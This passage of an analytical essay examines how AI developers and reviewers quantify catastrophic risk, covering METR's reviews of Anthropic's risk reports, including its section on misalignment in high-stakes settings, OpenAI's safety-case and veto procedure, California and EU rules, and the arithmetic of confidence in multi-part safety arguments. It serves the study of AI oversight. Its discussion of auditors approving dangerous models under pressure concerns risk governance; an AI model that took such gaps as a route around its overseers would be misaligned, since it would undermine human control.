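That agreement adds only a little evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can find a bad inference but not a fact that the company left out or never noticed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its own conclusions, so the veto does not count against this review. The veto matters more when no review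 appears, because outsiders can't tell whether nobody wrote one or the company blocked it.

METR's reviews of a different risk, the automation of research and development, show that a rating can be right even if the argument for it is poor. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from such automation as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

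One of METR's objections concerned a staff survey about what the model could do. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even a unanimous small survey can't support a strong claim. If 15 employees all answered "no", the Bayesian 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who would answer "yes" would still be 17%, assuming a uniform prior. The survey also measured opinions about the model rather than how often it could do the work.

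By August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but its best tests of the relevant skills no longer distinguished between models because the models did too well on them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), one of Anthropic's thresholds for concern about this risk is AI doubling the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. The company concluded that its models had not reached this point, but was "less confident" than before.

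In November, after getting much fuller access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR could have reached these different conclusions from the same estimate. Suppose the estimated speed-up has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.6 and a log standard deviation of 0.2. The mean is 1.63, so the best estimate is that the models have not doubled the pace. The 95% upper bound is 2.2, and there is a 13% chance that the speed-up is above 2. A company that judges by the mean would report that its models are below the threshold, while a reviewer could reasonably call it plausible that they have crossed it. There is a strong case for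 using the bound for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while a missed alarm means that no warning is given.

### What OpenAI and the law ask for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

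A Chinese news article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

- The training team writes the safety case.
- Someone outside that team writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
- The training team responds.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
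- If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause the affected runs.

None of these steps sets a maximum failure rate or a confidence level. The dissenting author has to assess the risk, but could do so in words rather than numbers.

The individual vetoes also add caution, because a run goes ahead only if the most pessimistic reviewer accepts it. This resembles the maxmin rule. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10% chance of blocking a safe one. If they judge independently, all three approve a dangerous run only 0.8% of the time, but at least one blocks a safe run 27% of the time. The protection is much weaker when all three read the same misleading test results. If their judgements always coincide, they approve 20% of dangerous runs, the same as a single reviewer.

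The main legal rules for frontier developers also leave companies to choose the probability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to two of these rules, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law gives figures for how severe the harm must be, but only the word "material" indicates how probable it must be, and one developer could read that as one in 100 and another as one in a million.

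Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers, words or both. Signatories set their own criteria for an acceptable risk, usually as levels of capability that a model must not reach, and must then allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. This margin makes the result more like a pessimistic bound than a mean, but the code doesn't fix a confidence level, so two companies with the same evidence could comply while using very different margins.

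Companies can also revise thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes its risk reports, as a voluntary framework. Between its previous risk report and the August one, the company updated the policy's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be cautious with a model that seems dangerous but is technically below the threshold. That may lead to sensible decisions, but outsiders can't predict them from the rating.

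It is also unclear what a company has to do after a bad rating. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. An acceptance threshold in aviation or nuclear power determines whether an operator may proceed, whereas a threshold with no decision attached only affects how the risk is described.

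### Seven claims at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of a frontier safety case. They chose an inability argument, which is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a certain harm, even without safeguards. The top claim, that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on the claims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

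Developers could no longer make this argument for the strongest models. According to SiliconANGLE, Mythos Preview could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities as of April 2026. But the arithmetic applies to any argument with the same structure.

Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold for the conclusion to follow. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, so 95% confidence overall requires 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27%, in each component. The sum-of-doubts method adds the probabilities that each component is wrong, so a total doubt of 5% allows 5%/7 = 0.71% for each, or about 99.3% confidence.

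They note that the result is for independent claims, but only the product method needs independence. However the components are related, the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a guaranteed minimum for overall confidence. If the components tend to be right or wrong together, the true confidence is higher than this minimum.

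| Confidence in each of seven components | Guaranteed minimum overall | Overall if independent | Overall if all are right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

Dependence therefore helps an argument whose parts must all hold, provided the confidence in each part is right, but it hurts an argument with backups. If a safety case has two separate arguments for the same claim and each has a 90% chance of being sound, at least one is sound with 99% probability if they are independent, but only 90% if they are always either both sound or both unsound. Barrett and colleagues suggest using several diverse arguments to reach higher confidence, which would work only to the extent that the arguments are actually diverse.

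They conjecture that 99.3% would be very hard to achieve for judgements about uncertain future events, and they expect a complete safety case to be even harder. An argument with 50 necessary components would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

### Confidence in a claim and the failure rate

When confidence in the top claim is 95%, the remaining 5% is doubt about whether the argument adequately supports the claim, not the chance that the system will cause harm. An unsupported claim can still be true, as METR found with Anthropic's February rating, and a model that does pose an unacceptable risk may never cause a disaster.

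Having 95% confidence that θ is below an acceptance threshold makes that threshold a 95% pessimistic bound on θ. Bounding the expected rate also requires a limit on how high θ could be if the claim is wrong. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it, but they give no general form for the function. The two-level formula from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini can provide one. Suppose a developer claims with 95% confidence that the chance of a major cyber disaster is at most 0.001 a year. If the chance is at most 0.01 when the claim is wrong, the expected chance is at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0015. If nobody can justify a limit below 1 for when the claim is wrong, the bound on the expected chance is about 0.05.

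In this example, raising the confidence to 99% would lower the first limit only to about 0.0011, but the second to 0.011. How much the extra confidence helps depends on how bad things could be if the argument failed, which the confidence figure doesn't include.

Barrett and colleagues repeat a recommendation by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that would make such cases clearer. A developer who wants to establish a probability should state it in the claim and build the argument to justify it, instead of attaching a probability to a finished argument. Engineers in other industries can sometimes rely on a standard that links a level of care to a failure rate. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

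### A panel of language models

To estimate confidence in each component, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others'. They used language models instead of human experts, so another team can rerun the panel with the same models and instructions and inspect the reasoning. This is difficult with human experts, such as the 12 who judged a safety function for Bloomfield and colleagues.

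A repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a panel of similar models may repeat one mistake many times. If ten panellists make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their answers makes the typical error about 3.2 times smaller than a single panellist's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 9%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of the same model usually failed together in the agents they tested, which gives some reason to expect correlated errors. A panel that judges a model from its own family may also share that model's blind spots.

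Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve the safety case by exposing its weakest parts. They recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the argument, and that the developer choose which doubts to investigate first partly by how much each one affects confidence in the top claim. For this purpose, the numbers only have to be good enough to rank the doubts. If confidence is put at 97% when it should be 92%, engineers might still investigate the right problem, but the developer could make the wrong decision about deployment.

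### Whether these cases can bear numbers

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can support deployment decisions at all. The essay criticises proposals to make a company halt development if it cannot convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements", and commercial pressure would push them towards approval.

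Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and auditors approve 95% of the safe ones and 30% of the dangerous ones. An approved model then has a 7% chance of being dangerous. If pressure leads the auditors to approve 80% of the dangerous models, that chance rises to 17%, which is so close to the original 20% that approval is almost worthless as evidence of safety. The problem is the same whether the auditors report a mean, a bound or a verbal rating.

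Westover's second objection would apply even if risk assessment were perfect. A developer that never deploys a dangerous model could still have its weights or methods stolen. A failure rate per request leaves out this harm, because the harm does not depend on how many requests the developer's own system handles. A safety case for training, like the kind OpenAI proposes, could include the risk of theft, but the failure rate would have to be per training run or per year.

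Westover wants researchers to develop a proper science of risk assessment. In the meantime, Westover recommends restrictions that don't require estimating a model's failure rate, such as barring developers from using models less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is easier to check than a safety case, but it delays the use of safe models as much as dangerous ones.

Safety engineers have a different idea of what a safety case is for. Feakins and colleagues say it must be a defensible argument that the system is "acceptably safe". The argument doesn't need a single overall probability, provided critics can examine each step. Feakins and colleagues also say developers must maintain the case from early development onwards, which fits OpenAI's plan to pause training when a new problem undermines the argument. But somebody still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. A well-structured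 argument can hide disagreement about this, for example if a reviewer accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and the public would accept only one in a million.

Developers can count break-ins, blocked requests and failed tests, and report both a mean and a bound for each. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes, so a figure such as 0.00001 would come almost entirely from judgement. Stating the figure would still show which assumptions matter and let reviewers recalculate it with different assumptions, as long as readers did not mistake it for a measurement.

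Developers could also make their confidence testable by forecasting errors in their own safety cases. For example, a company that gives each of 20 important claims a 5% chance of needing a serious correction within a year should expect about one correction. If the claims are independent and the 5% is accurate, the chance of four or more corrections is less than 2%, so a regulator who saw four would have good reason to put less trust in the company's next claim of 95% confidence.
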